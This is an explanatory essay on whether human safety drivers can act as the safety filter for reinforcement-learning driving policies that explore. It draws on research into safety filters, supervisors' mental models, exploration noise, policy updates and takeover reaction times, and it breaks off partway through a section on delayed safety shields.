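# Human supervisors as the safety filter for learned policies that explore

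## What is a safety filter, and what must a person do to be one?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A bad trial is harmless in a video game or simulator but can kill someone on a road, so developers who let a learning system control a real car put a safety driver in the driver's seat to watch and take over before harm occurs. Control engineers call an automatic device with the same duty a safety filter. They have worked out in some detail what such a device needs to succeed, and the safety driver can be judged against the same standard.

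### Trial and error in a car

Suppose a car is learning to keep to its lane. Several times a second, its computer receives an observation (a camera image and the current speed) and chooses an action (a steering angle and a target speed). The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and it is usually a neural network. Each action earns a reward, such as the number of metres travelled since the previous action, and the rewards stop when the safety driver has to take over. After a stretch of driving, the learning algorithm updates the network so that actions that preceded a high total reward become more likely. The car then drives again with the updated policy.

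The update needs something to compare, so the car must sometimes do things that its current policy does not rate best. This is called exploration. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems in the field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that the common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats untried actions optimistically until experience corrects the estimate. For steering, which varies continuously, designers often add random noise to the policy's output instead. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated methods, which stick with one unusual course of action for a while, could do more harm than random ones. That seems right for a car, because a random steering command that lasts a tenth of a second barely changes its path, whereas driving on the wrong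 side of the road for a minute could cause a crash.

The learner cannot simply leave out the dangerous actions, because at the start nothing marks them as dangerous. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues make this point in *Trial without Error* (2017) about model-free learners, which estimate how good actions are without building a model of how the world responds. Without prior knowledge, such a learner avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it, or a similar one, and getting the bad result. For example, a huge penalty for hitting pedestrians does not keep the learner from hitting the first one.

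Three methods can reduce the number of dangerous trials on the road, but none guarantees that there will be zero. The car can practise in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues think it infeasible for many tasks to simulate people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. It can begin by imitating a human driver, but even small departures from the demonstrations can be unsafe, and later reinforcement learning can reintroduce dangerous behaviour. A learner that builds a model might work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid certain substances to which nobody has ever been exposed.

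Supervising an exploring policy also differs from supervising a finished system under test. Engineers freeze the policy for a test, so a driver who spends weeks with it can learn that it brakes late for cyclists, and the engineers can measure its failure profile (how often it fails, in what ways and with how much warning). An exploring policy changes while the driver supervises it. The next update may remove a familiar fault or introduce a new one, and the noise added for exploration makes even the current version behave differently at the same bend on successive laps.

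### The parts of a safety filter

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the engineering literature, defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The filter has three parts. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe in the current state. If it is not, an intervention rule determines whether to replace the action or adjust it just enough to make it acceptable. A fallback policy supplies the safe alternative, such as braking in lane. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the same three parts in a filter around a policy that is still learning.

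The filter keeps the car safe by induction. Suppose that the fallback, started now, would bring the car safely to rest. The monitor passes a proposed action only if the fallback would still work from wherever that action leads. If the action fails the check, the filter applies the fallback, which works from the current state. Either way, the fallback still works at the next check, so checking one step at a time protects the car indefinitely. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) requires that the system start inside the set of states that the fallback can keep safe, and that the filter reject every action that fails the check. If the filter misses even one such action, the guarantee no longer holds.

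Safety filters depend on the difference between a car that has not crashed and a car that can still avoid crashing. The literature uses "safe state" for both conditions, which causes confusion. A state is recoverable if some available sequence of actions still avoids harm. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an unrecoverable state in which a drone has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to miss it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another, in which an intact car is on a slope too steep for its engine and no sequence of controls can prevent a crash at the bottom.

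Whether a state is recoverable depends on who or what carries out the fallback. A car at 50 km/h that immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 14 metres, so it can stop before it reaches a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead. If the braking has to come from a person who needs one second to react, the car travels about 14 metres before it starts to slow. It then needs about 28 metres in total to stop, so the same state is not recoverable.

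Hsu and colleagues also describe an ideal filter, which overrides an action only if it would immediately take the system out of the largest possible set of recoverable states. With such a filter, an ordinary learning algorithm could explore freely without considering safety. Engineers cannot compute this filter for most robots of practical interest, so formal methods such as shields and control barrier functions allow less freedom in order to be tractable. Too much caution also causes problems. The review cites prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Similarly, a safety driver who seizes the wheel at every wobble protects the car but prevents the policy from learning what happens after a wobble.

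### A person between the policy and the road

None of the three parts requires a computer, although the definition specifies an automatic process. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) shows how to put a person in the same position with any learning algorithm. A piece of software called the protocol program sits between the agent (the learning program) and its environment. It passes observations and rewards to the agent and actions to the environment, and the person can change any of them without looking inside the agent.

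In their example, an agent moves through a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. At each step, the person checks whether the agent's chosen move leads into lava. If not, the move goes ahead. If it does, the person blocks it, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and gives it a penalty at least as large as the one for lava. The agent receives no sign that anyone stepped in. The person's check is the monitor, the decision to block is the intervention rule, and staying put is the fallback.

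Abel and colleagues prove a small theorem about how much the person must know. Suppose the person can estimate the long-run value of every action in every state to within an error β, and the protocol blocks each action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the best estimate. The best action is then never blocked, since two errors of β can put its estimate at most 2β below the best one, and every allowed action is at most 4β worse than the best. The proof bounds each action separately, so losses of that size could add up over a long drive. It is encouraging that the theorem requires only approximate knowledge, but the person must have that knowledge in every state, including the odd ones that only an exploring policy would enter.

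Abel and colleagues used a program in place of a human overseer in their experiments, because they judged that a real person would slow training too much. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, the program blocked every action that would take the paddle over a speed limit. Across 400,000 actions, an agent without this protection earned total returns about five times worse than one with it. The result supports having an overseer block unsafe actions, but it is little evidence of how reliably a human would do so.

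The person's job is harder in a car than on the grid. On the grid, standing still carries no penalty and is always safe. A car at 50 km/h has no such neutral move, so a driver who cancels the policy's steering command must choose another to replace it. The person on the grid can also check each proposed move before it happens, as an automatic filter does, and as the overseers did in the slowed-down Atari games on which Saunders and colleagues tried out human intervention. A safety driver isn't shown the next steering command and sees its effect only when the car begins to swerve, after the action has started.

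Regulators still give this job to drivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles defines a test driver as a licensed person in the driver's seat who can take over and is expected to monitor the driving environment and supervise the vehicle and its automated system.

### The three tasks and the harm rate

A person acting as the safety filter for a learned driving policy has three tasks. The supervisor may foresee the unsafe action, for example by knowing before a bend that the policy is likely to cut it. The supervisor must recognise the action as unsafe while the state is still recoverable, and must then intervene with a correction that does not itself cause harm. A supervisor who wrenches the wheel away from the kerb and into oncoming traffic has recognised the danger in time but intervened incorrectly.

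An overseer does not always need foresight. Saunders and colleagues describe some catastrophes as locally avoidable, meaning that a correction made just before the event still prevents it. For these, the overseer only has to see that harm is imminent and know one action that averts it. Abel and colleagues explain that a very slow car can brake at the last second before an obstacle, but if the car has a lot of momentum, the person has to recognise the danger some time earlier. Foresight gives the overseer time for the other two tasks. For example, a driver who expects trouble at a bend already has a hand on the wheel and has decided which way to turn it.

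The last two tasks combine in a simple formula:

harm rate = rate of unsafe actions × (1 − p_t × p_c)

An unsafe action here is one that would lead to harm if nobody corrected it. The supervisor recognises such an action while the state is still recoverable with probability p_t, and then intervenes correctly with probability p_c. Foresight has no term of its own because it works by raising p_t and p_c.

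Suppose an exploring policy takes 10 unsafe actions an hour, with p_t = 0.99 and p_c = 0.98. The product is about 0.97, so roughly 3% of unsafe actions end in harm. That is 0.3 harms an hour, or one every three hours and twenty minutes. Even if the supervisor recognized every unsafe action, wrong corrections would still cause 0.2 harms an hour. To reduce the rate to one harm in a thousand hours, the supervisor could fail on only one unsafe action in ten thousand.

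The other way to reduce the rate of harm is to make the policy take fewer unsafe actions. If unsafe actions came once in a hundred hours, the same supervisor would allow one harm in about 3,400 hours. This calculation assumes that p_t and p_c stay constant, but a person who has to act every six minutes is doing a rather different job from one who has to act every few weeks. Studies of attention and of takeovers test this assumption. The formula also omits harm from unnecessary interventions.

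### Early doubts, and the case for a person anyway

Amodei and colleagues considered human oversight as a route to safe exploration and saw two obstacles. The agent might need to take too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or take them too fast for a person to judge. The first obstacle would be reduced if the agent could tell which of its actions are risky and ask only about those. They considered building this ability a key challenge, along with finding something safe for the agent to do while it waits for an answer.

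Theorists have since made progress on reducing how many questions an agent must ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do instead of acting. They score it by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because one irreparable mistake ruins the whole run, however good the average. They show that, in general, an agent must keep asking at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, the rate of questions can fall to zero while the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to settings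 where actions permanently change what comes later. The 2024 model does not resolve the objection about speed, though, because it assumes the mentor answers within the same step as the question, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver thinks.

Saunders and colleagues wrote in 2017 that human oversight was then the only way to avoid every accident in complex real-world domains, because nothing else could cope with the variety. A programmer can write a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, and Amodei and colleagues agree that such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Traffic doesn't meet those conditions, but a person can recognise a kind of accident that no one thought to list.

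These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Saunders and colleagues claim that people were the best filter available, which could be true even if people were a poor one, and they add that the environment must move slowly enough for a person to intervene. Amodei and colleagues allow that a quadcopter far enough from the ground can explore safely, because a human has ample time to rescue it. In both papers, whether a person can serve as the filter depends on how much time there is between the first sign of an error and the last moment at which someone can correct it. A car in a three-metre lane with oncoming traffic leaves much less time than a quadcopter high in open air.

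## Can a supervisor foresee what an exploring policy will do?

A safety driver anticipates what a system will do using a mental model of when it works and when it fails, which the driver builds mostly by watching. Noise and frequent updates make an exploring policy harder to learn this way. Learned policies also sometimes fail in situations that look easy to a person. Most of the evidence comes from people working with classifiers or finished driver-assistance systems, so it may not fully apply to a policy in training.

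### How people learn when a machine fails

The clearest experiments use a game. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), paid online workers watched objects such as small red circles come down an assembly line while an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. A worker could accept the label or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to inspect the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

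Workers did learn this, but slowly. One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. After an early loss, the worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. The worker took about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike.

Failures were harder to learn, and scores fell, when Marvin failed on two combinations of features (red squares and small circles, say) instead of one. Randomness also made failures harder to learn. Workers still improved with practice if Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. But if Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and also on 15% of the rest, workers barely improved, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues dropped the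 lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may somewhat overstate how well people learn.

An exploring policy is much like that last Marvin. It may usually cut a certain bend but occasionally get round it safely because of a random push. A random push may also send it towards the kerb on a straight road where it usually does well.

A good mental model helps a driver. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify predictable automation failures, then compared how they handled predictable and unpredictable ones. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when the failure was predictable. The study is small, but it supports the idea that foresight raises the chance of recognising an unsafe action in time.

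Robot policies are harder to learn than Marvin, because the learner has to predict a whole sequence of moves. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of simulated robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi robot that delivered a package on a four-by-three grid, with a penalty for mud and a bonus for recharge stations. Narayan notes that in earlier studies of this kind, people's understanding of nuanced policies seemed to reach a ceiling, even after several kinds of help. In the new study, people remembered a policy better if they had also seen incorrect demonstrations and explained their own predictions aloud.

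The people who predicted best in Narayan's study inferred what the robot gained from its moves, then used that to work out what it would do next. This works if the robot is good at collecting its reward, as Narayan's robots were, but a policy in its first minutes of training is not. A driver may know that the car earns reward for distance travelled and still have no idea which way it will steer.

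### Random noise

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow a lane, with a safety driver on board. To make the car explore, they added noise to the policy's actions with a rule called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

x(t+1) = x(t) + θ(μ − x(t)) + σε

Here x(t) is the noise added to the action at step t, and μ is the value the noise tends to return to. At each step the noise moves a fraction θ of the way back to μ and then changes by a new random amount, σε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A larger θ returns the noise to μ faster, and a larger σ makes the random changes bigger.

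In the simulator, Kendall and colleagues got the best results with θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. With μ set to zero, the rule becomes x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 0.4ε. If the driver knew x(t) exactly, ε would be the only unknown, so the next value would have a standard deviation of 0.40 around 0.4x(t).

If the driver knows nothing about the current deviation, the relevant spread is the long-run one, at which the variance v stays the same from one step to the next. This requires v = 0.16v + 0.16, which gives v ≈ 0.19 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. Perfect knowledge of the current deviation therefore narrows the forecast only from 0.44 to 0.40, and two steps ahead the spread is back to 0.43. The diagram of the control system gives a rate of ten steps a second, so this knowledge is out of date before the driver can move a hand. In reality the driver knows even less, because the car's motion mixes the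 noise with the policy's own steering.

These values are from the simulator. Kendall and colleagues adjusted the noise on the real car so that the car behaved much as it had in simulation, and the exact figures may have differed.

They also report that they had to tune the noise carefully, because its usefulness for learning traded off directly against the safety driver's comfort. Noise with low variance that returns quickly to its mean is easier to anticipate, while noise with high variance takes the car through more varied states and actions. "Easier to anticipate" presumably means that the car stays close to the path the policy would have taken without noise. It can't mean that the driver can guess the next push, since a quick return to the mean makes successive pushes more nearly independent. With θ = 0.05 and the same σ, the driver could predict each value of the noise much better from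 the one before, but the long-run spread would be about 1.28 instead of 0.44, and the car would drift a long way from that path.

The noise is less of a problem than the one-step calculation suggests, because pushes that change ten times a second partly cancel out before they move a 500-kilogram car far sideways, and a driver can get used to a wobble of roughly constant size. The driver also knew when to expect the noise, having started each episode as either a training run with it or a test run without it. But the driver can't count on the noise fading. Kendall and colleagues gave it a half-life of 250 episodes, and their longer training run on the car lasted 35, so the noise was still at over 90% of its starting strength when that run ended.

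### Updates that change the policy

Even if the noise is a wobble around the policy's own path, the driver still has to know that path, and training keeps changing it. In the same trial, the computer ran 250 optimisation steps between episodes, which took about 25 seconds, while the driver brought the car back to the centre of the lane. The quicker of the two training runs covered 195.5 metres in 11 episodes, so the driver saw an average of about 18 metres of driving before the policy could change again. By comparison, Marvin's partner needed dozens of examples to learn one fixed rule.

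An update that makes an AI system more accurate can still make the human-AI team perform worse, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) show in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors where the user has learned to trust the system. In their example, a doctor uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and learns over a year that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

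*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of the same work, describes a test of this idea with Marvin. For the first 75 rounds Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would earn nothing on average. An update then raised its accuracy to 85% for the next 75. Some workers got a compatible update, which only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for instance, it now failed only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which added errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. The compatible update raised the team's score. Teams that got the incompatible update did worse than teams that got no update, because the workers had to learn the new pattern of failures from scratch.

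Incompatible updates also seem to be normal. The same researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time. But of the cases that the old model got right, the new model got only 40% to 76% right, depending on the task and type of model.

Developers can reduce this problem by adding a term to the training objective that penalises errors on cases the old model handled correctly. Bansal and colleagues found that a modest penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a strong one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user, and reports trade-offs that were better on average but varied widely between users. Its test used existing data sets, in which a "user"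 could be a category such as husbands or wives, so it doesn't replicate the experiment with people. Fitting the penalty to one user would still suit a car with one regular safety driver.

The remedy is harder to apply to an exploring policy, because the penalty requires a correct answer for each case and nobody has a list of correct steering angles for every moment on the road. Marvin's users also had 75 rounds before their single update, whereas Kendall's driver could face a new policy after every episode. However, a driver who has had no time to form firm expectations has fewer that an update can violate. The doctor's kind of mistake seems more likely later in training, for example when an update damages the policy's ability to drive through a junction it has already handled well twenty times. Neural networks can lose old skills this way as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic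 forgetting.

Some Tesla drivers describe something similar with a finished product. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, they complained of sudden, harsh braking and had the impression that it was linked to the company's switch from radar to cameras. One driver recalled emergency braking on an interstate at midday, in perfect weather, that slowed the car from 80 miles an hour to about 40 almost instantly. The driver avoided the system for the next month or so.

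### Failures in easy places

People tend to judge how hard a situation is by how hard they would find it themselves, so they would least expect trouble on a motorway in perfect weather. A learned policy may fail in quite different situations from those a person would find hard. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues call one source of this difference a representation mismatch. Two situations that look identical to the person may differ in some feature that affects the machine's behavior, so its failures look random to the person even if they follow a strict rule. For example, a camera-based policy might fail whenever a shadow crosses the lane at a certain angle, and the driver might never notice the connection.

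A computer can detect some of the information that the supervisor is missing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an automatic monitor that predicts a failure when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's actions are also unusually spread out. The monitor predicted 91% of failures. A version that raised the alarm when either sign appeared caught failures sooner but gave more false alarms, which the paper considers acceptable if a failure could endanger people. A safety driver can't see either sign through the windscreen, but a dashboard light could pass the warning on. I expect such a monitor to give more false alarms with an exploring policy, because exploration is meant to produce unfamiliar situations and varied actions.

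Drivers can also miss a failure they have been warned about. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers each supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car for 30 minutes. The car then followed another vehicle that suddenly changed lanes to reveal a stationary object, either a rubbish bag or a car. In the two experiments behind the main result, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

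*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those 76 drives more fully. A person in the back seat simulated the automation, at speeds up to 70 km/h. Before the drive, the researchers told the drivers to supervise continuously, to intervene when necessary, and that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers were taught this in a classroom. During the drive, reminders appeared if a driver looked away too long or too often. Drivers could first see the object from the top of a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The lead vehicle then hid it until about 3 seconds remained. The automated car did not brake or give a warning.

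Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference, as 9 of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Of the drivers who crashed, about half never steered, and 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had received a correct description of the failure, but half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have shaped their expectations more.

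This experiment tests only one kind of failure, in which the car carries on when it should have acted. An exploring policy may also swerve for no reason, and Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that hands on the wheel could help then, because a driver may counter-steer by reflex. The car was also not learning, so the result applies best to a policy late in training, which has driven well for long enough that the driver trusts it.

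Supervising a car may be hard partly because the supervisor has to predict what the car will do as well as what other road users will do. A driver who sees a pedestrian near the kerb predicts a step into the road and slows down. A supervisor must also predict whether the car will respond. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most drivers acted proactively on hazards when they drove manually. When they supervised while the car handled steering and speed, their first manoeuvre came later and left less time before a potential collision. The delay could come from waiting to see what the car would do, although other explanations are possible.

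### Expecting failure without predicting it

A defender of human supervision could reply that the driver doesn't need to predict each error. Early policies fail crudely and often, so the driver can expect the car to leave the lane at any moment and stop it when it does. When Kendall and colleagues let random actions drive their car, the safety driver had to take over every 7.35 metres on average. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed lasted only 22.7 metres. Episodes ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, and at that speed 7.35 metres takes under three seconds.

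The test-track results give this reply some support. None of the 26 drivers who reported low trust in the automation hit the object, while 21 of the 46 who reported high trust did. The low-trust drivers also began to steer earlier, at a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust drivers. They didn't count on the car to deal with whatever appeared in the lane, though they knew no more than the other drivers about what that would be. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, which weakens the evidence, because a driver who has just hit something may explain the crash by saying that the car seemed trustworthy.

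A driver who expects failure and takes over at the first sign of trouble also may not hold back the training, at least in simple lane-following. Kendall and colleagues found in simulation that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy.

The reply works well for a slow car on an empty private road, where braking is a safe response to almost any mistake. In traffic, the right correction depends on the mistake. Even a driver who is ready for anything must first find out whether the car is drifting towards the kerb or the oncoming lane, and whether there is room to brake. DeGuzman's drivers could start assessing the situation before a predictable failure happened, but with an unpredictable one, a driver can only start after the car has begun to go wrong.

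General suspicion is also hard to keep up once the policy stops making visible errors. In Kendall's trial, the better policy drove the whole 250-metre road without an intervention after 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes. A driver who keeps supervising such a policy starts to have the same reassuring experience as the drivers on the test track, but the noise and the next update can still produce an error that the driver has never seen.

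## Is there enough time to recognise an unsafe action and stop it?

A supervisor who has not foreseen an error can only react to it, and has to do so before the car runs out of safe options.

Response time runs from the first visible sign of the unsafe action until the correction takes effect. The supervisor has to see that something is wrong, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot. The car then takes time to turn its front wheels or build brake pressure. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the driver's response into similar stages and cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back from another task than to perceive and process the signal to take over. A safety driver with both hands on the wheel avoids most of that movement, but still has to see the error and decide what to do.

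### Harm that a late correction can prevent

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a last-moment correction can prevent it. In the video game Pong, they declared a zone at the bottom of the screen off limits to the agent's paddle, and a human overseer could keep the paddle out by moving it up at the last moment. Losing a point is usually not locally avoidable, because the agent often makes its critical mistake hundreds of frames before the ball gets past. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, but they note that driving has both kinds.

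A car creeping towards a parked van at 5 km/h is a locally avoidable case. Braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about 14 centimetres, so a supervisor who needs a full second to react can still prevent a collision when the van is two metres away.

Suppose the policy drives at 90 km/h towards a bend with a radius of 50 metres. If the tyres can supply 7 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, the car can hold the bend only below about 67 km/h. It has to start braking about 20 metres before the bend to slow to that speed, and a supervisor who takes one second to react has to recognise the danger 25 metres before that. At that point the car is in its lane on a straight road with nothing in front of it. Once it slides wide in the bend, a correction is unlikely to keep it on the road.

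Other traffic can also leave a supervisor with no safe way to intervene at the last moment. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a collision involving a Waymo prototype in Mountain View, California. A pedestrian had started to cross at a junction, and the car decided to yield but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution. By then, another car was yielding in front and a vehicle was changing lanes behind, so the driver could do little except brake. Braking dealt with the danger to the pedestrian, but the vehicle behind ran into the prototype.

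### A steering error

For a policy that explores by varying its steering, a typical unsafe action is an unwanted curve, and the available time is easy to calculate. A car that moves at speed v along a curve of radius R travels a distance vt in time t and shifts sideways by about (vt)²/2R. If the car has a lateral margin d before it hits the kerb or enters the oncoming lane, it uses up that margin after

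t ≈ √(2dR)/v

With a margin of 1 metre and a radius of 20 metres, this gives 2.3 seconds at 10 km/h and 0.46 seconds at 50 km/h.

The supervisor has less time than that, because the car is already pointing out of its lane when the correction starts and keeps drifting until it is straight again. If the supervisor steers back as sharply as the policy steered away, the car drifts as far during the correction as it did before. The correction therefore has to take effect before the car has drifted across half the margin, which happens at time √(dR)/v.

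| Speed | Radius of the unwanted curve | Time until a 1 m margin is gone | Latest time for an equally sharp correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 20 m | 2.28 s | 1.61 s |
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 0.76 s | 0.54 s |
| 50 km/h | 20 m | 0.46 s | 0.32 s |
| 10 km/h | 100 m | 5.09 s | 3.60 s |
| 30 km/h | 100 m | 1.70 s | 1.20 s |
| 50 km/h | 100 m | 1.02 s | 0.72 s |

The 20-metre curve at 50 km/h is an extreme case because it requires a sideways acceleration of 9.6 metres per second squared, about the most that ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The 100-metre curve requires only a fifth of that, roughly what a driver might produce on an ordinary bend, and it still leaves just 0.72 seconds. The formula assumes that the wheels turn instantly. In a real car the error builds up more gradually, which gives the supervisor a little more time, but the correction also takes effect gradually.

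Halving the speed doubles the time a supervisor has to recognise an unsafe action and stop it, whereas doubling the margin of space adds only 41%. The 10 km/h limit in Kendall's trial therefore gave the safety driver far more time than a wider lane would have.

The sideways movement also starts slowly, so the driver may not notice it immediately. On the 20-metre curve at 10 km/h, the car takes 0.72 seconds to move its first 10 centimetres sideways. A driver who notices nothing until then has 0.89 of the original 1.61 seconds left. Keeping hands on the wheel may help, because the driver can feel the wheel turn before the car visibly moves.

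### Measured response times

Most experiments have timed ordinary drivers when the car calls them back from another activity. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants to examine take-over time, the time from an alert or a critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average of 520 reported means was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the means varied between experimental conditions, so we can infer little from it about how much individual drivers varied.

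Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People tend to take longer when they have more time, averaging 3.95 seconds in non-urgent situations and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones.

Few of these participants were doing a safety driver's job. Zhang and colleagues left out studies that required a hand on the wheel, and in 377 of the 520 conditions the drivers were doing another task when they had to take over. Times were shorter in conditions closer to supervision, averaging 2.14 seconds in cars with partial automation, where the driver has to monitor the road. Their fitted model implies about 1.8 seconds for a driver in such a car who has no other task, receives no alert and faces an urgent situation. It implies about 2.2 seconds if the driver also has to take other road users into account.

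Practice might make a safety driver faster than this, since drivers in the pooled experiments were about a second quicker the second time they took over. But an exploring policy gives no alert, and alerts reduced take-over time by about 0.6 seconds in the studies that compared take-overs with and without them.

Road tests provide the closest evidence about trained supervisors. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that California at first required companies to report how long their test drivers took to take manual control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 such takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated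 an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

That is less than half the average in the pooled experiments, which suggests that trained drivers in real cars respond faster. But the comparison is loose because the companies timed their own drivers, and the nearly fourfold gap between the quickest and slowest manufacturer may partly reflect differences in how they measured. The averages also don't separate drivers who had their hands on the wheel from those who didn't. They describe takeovers after the automation disengaged and prompted the driver to take control, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice an error without a prompt.

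Taken at face value, 1.14 seconds is short enough to make a correction on the 20-metre curve at 10 km/h, but too long at 50 km/h, even on the 100-metre curve.

Recent work suggests that steering design can shorten a driver's response time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers, with haptic shared control, in which both apply force to the wheel and the driver feels what the automation is doing. When the automation failed in a simulation, drivers reacted faster under haptic shared control. Their minimum time to collision during a silent failure was also longer, so they kept more of their safety margin.

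Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference in Pipkorn's test-track experiment, but the car carried on towards an object, so drivers felt nothing unusual through the wheel.

### The slowest responses

Even if supervisors respond fast enough on average, they can still fail to stop many harmful errors in time. Zhang and colleagues warn that outliers determine the risk of collision, and they caution against using their mean times to decide how much time is safe. Liang and colleagues note that take-over times are typically right-skewed, so a non-negligible share of drivers need much longer than the average.

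A rough calculation shows how much the slowest responses matter. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a salient red stop sign, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. That mean is close to the fastest in the literature. Suppose a supervisor makes the correction on the 20-metre curve just as quickly, and response times follow a right-skewed log-normal distribution. At 10 km/h, where the limit is 1.61 seconds, about one response in 125 would come too late. At 20 km/h, the limit is 0.80 seconds, and more than half would come too late.

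With ten such errors an hour, responding late to one in 125 would lead to about one harm every 12.5 hours, even if every correction is right. To reduce late responses to one in 10,000, the supervisor would need 2.3 seconds to respond, more than two and a half times the average response time, and the car would have to stay below about 7 km/h.

These figures are probably optimistic. A small steering error is harder to see than a red sign, and the people in the experiment knew what they were waiting for. The log-normal curve may also underestimate how often very slow responses occur, because it treats a driver who has fallen asleep as an extreme case of normal variation. Choosing quick drivers reduces the variation between people but does not prevent lapses.

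Some drivers do not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported mean response times exclude these drivers, which makes responses look faster than they are. The survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that 38% of participants in a test-track study by Victor and colleagues did nothing when the car drifted into an adjacent lane.

Liang and colleagues propose giving slower drivers more notice. The car would predict how long each driver needs, add a buffer and issue its alert that far in advance. This could work when the car can predict when it will reach the limit of its abilities, such as at the end of a mapped road. An exploring policy usually can't give such notice, because it does not identify its next action as a mistake beforehand.

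### The supervisor as a delayed filter

Engineers have studied how delay affects automatic filters, where the problem is easier to define. One such filter is a shield, which is computed from a model and a formal safety rule. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) covers shields whose sensor data arrive late.

One way to build a shield, which filters an agent's actions, is to treat driving as a game between the agent and its environment. At each step the environment makes a move, such as another car accelerating, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. An algorithm solves the game by finding, for each state, every action that leaves the agent able to avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield lets those actions through and replaces the rest.

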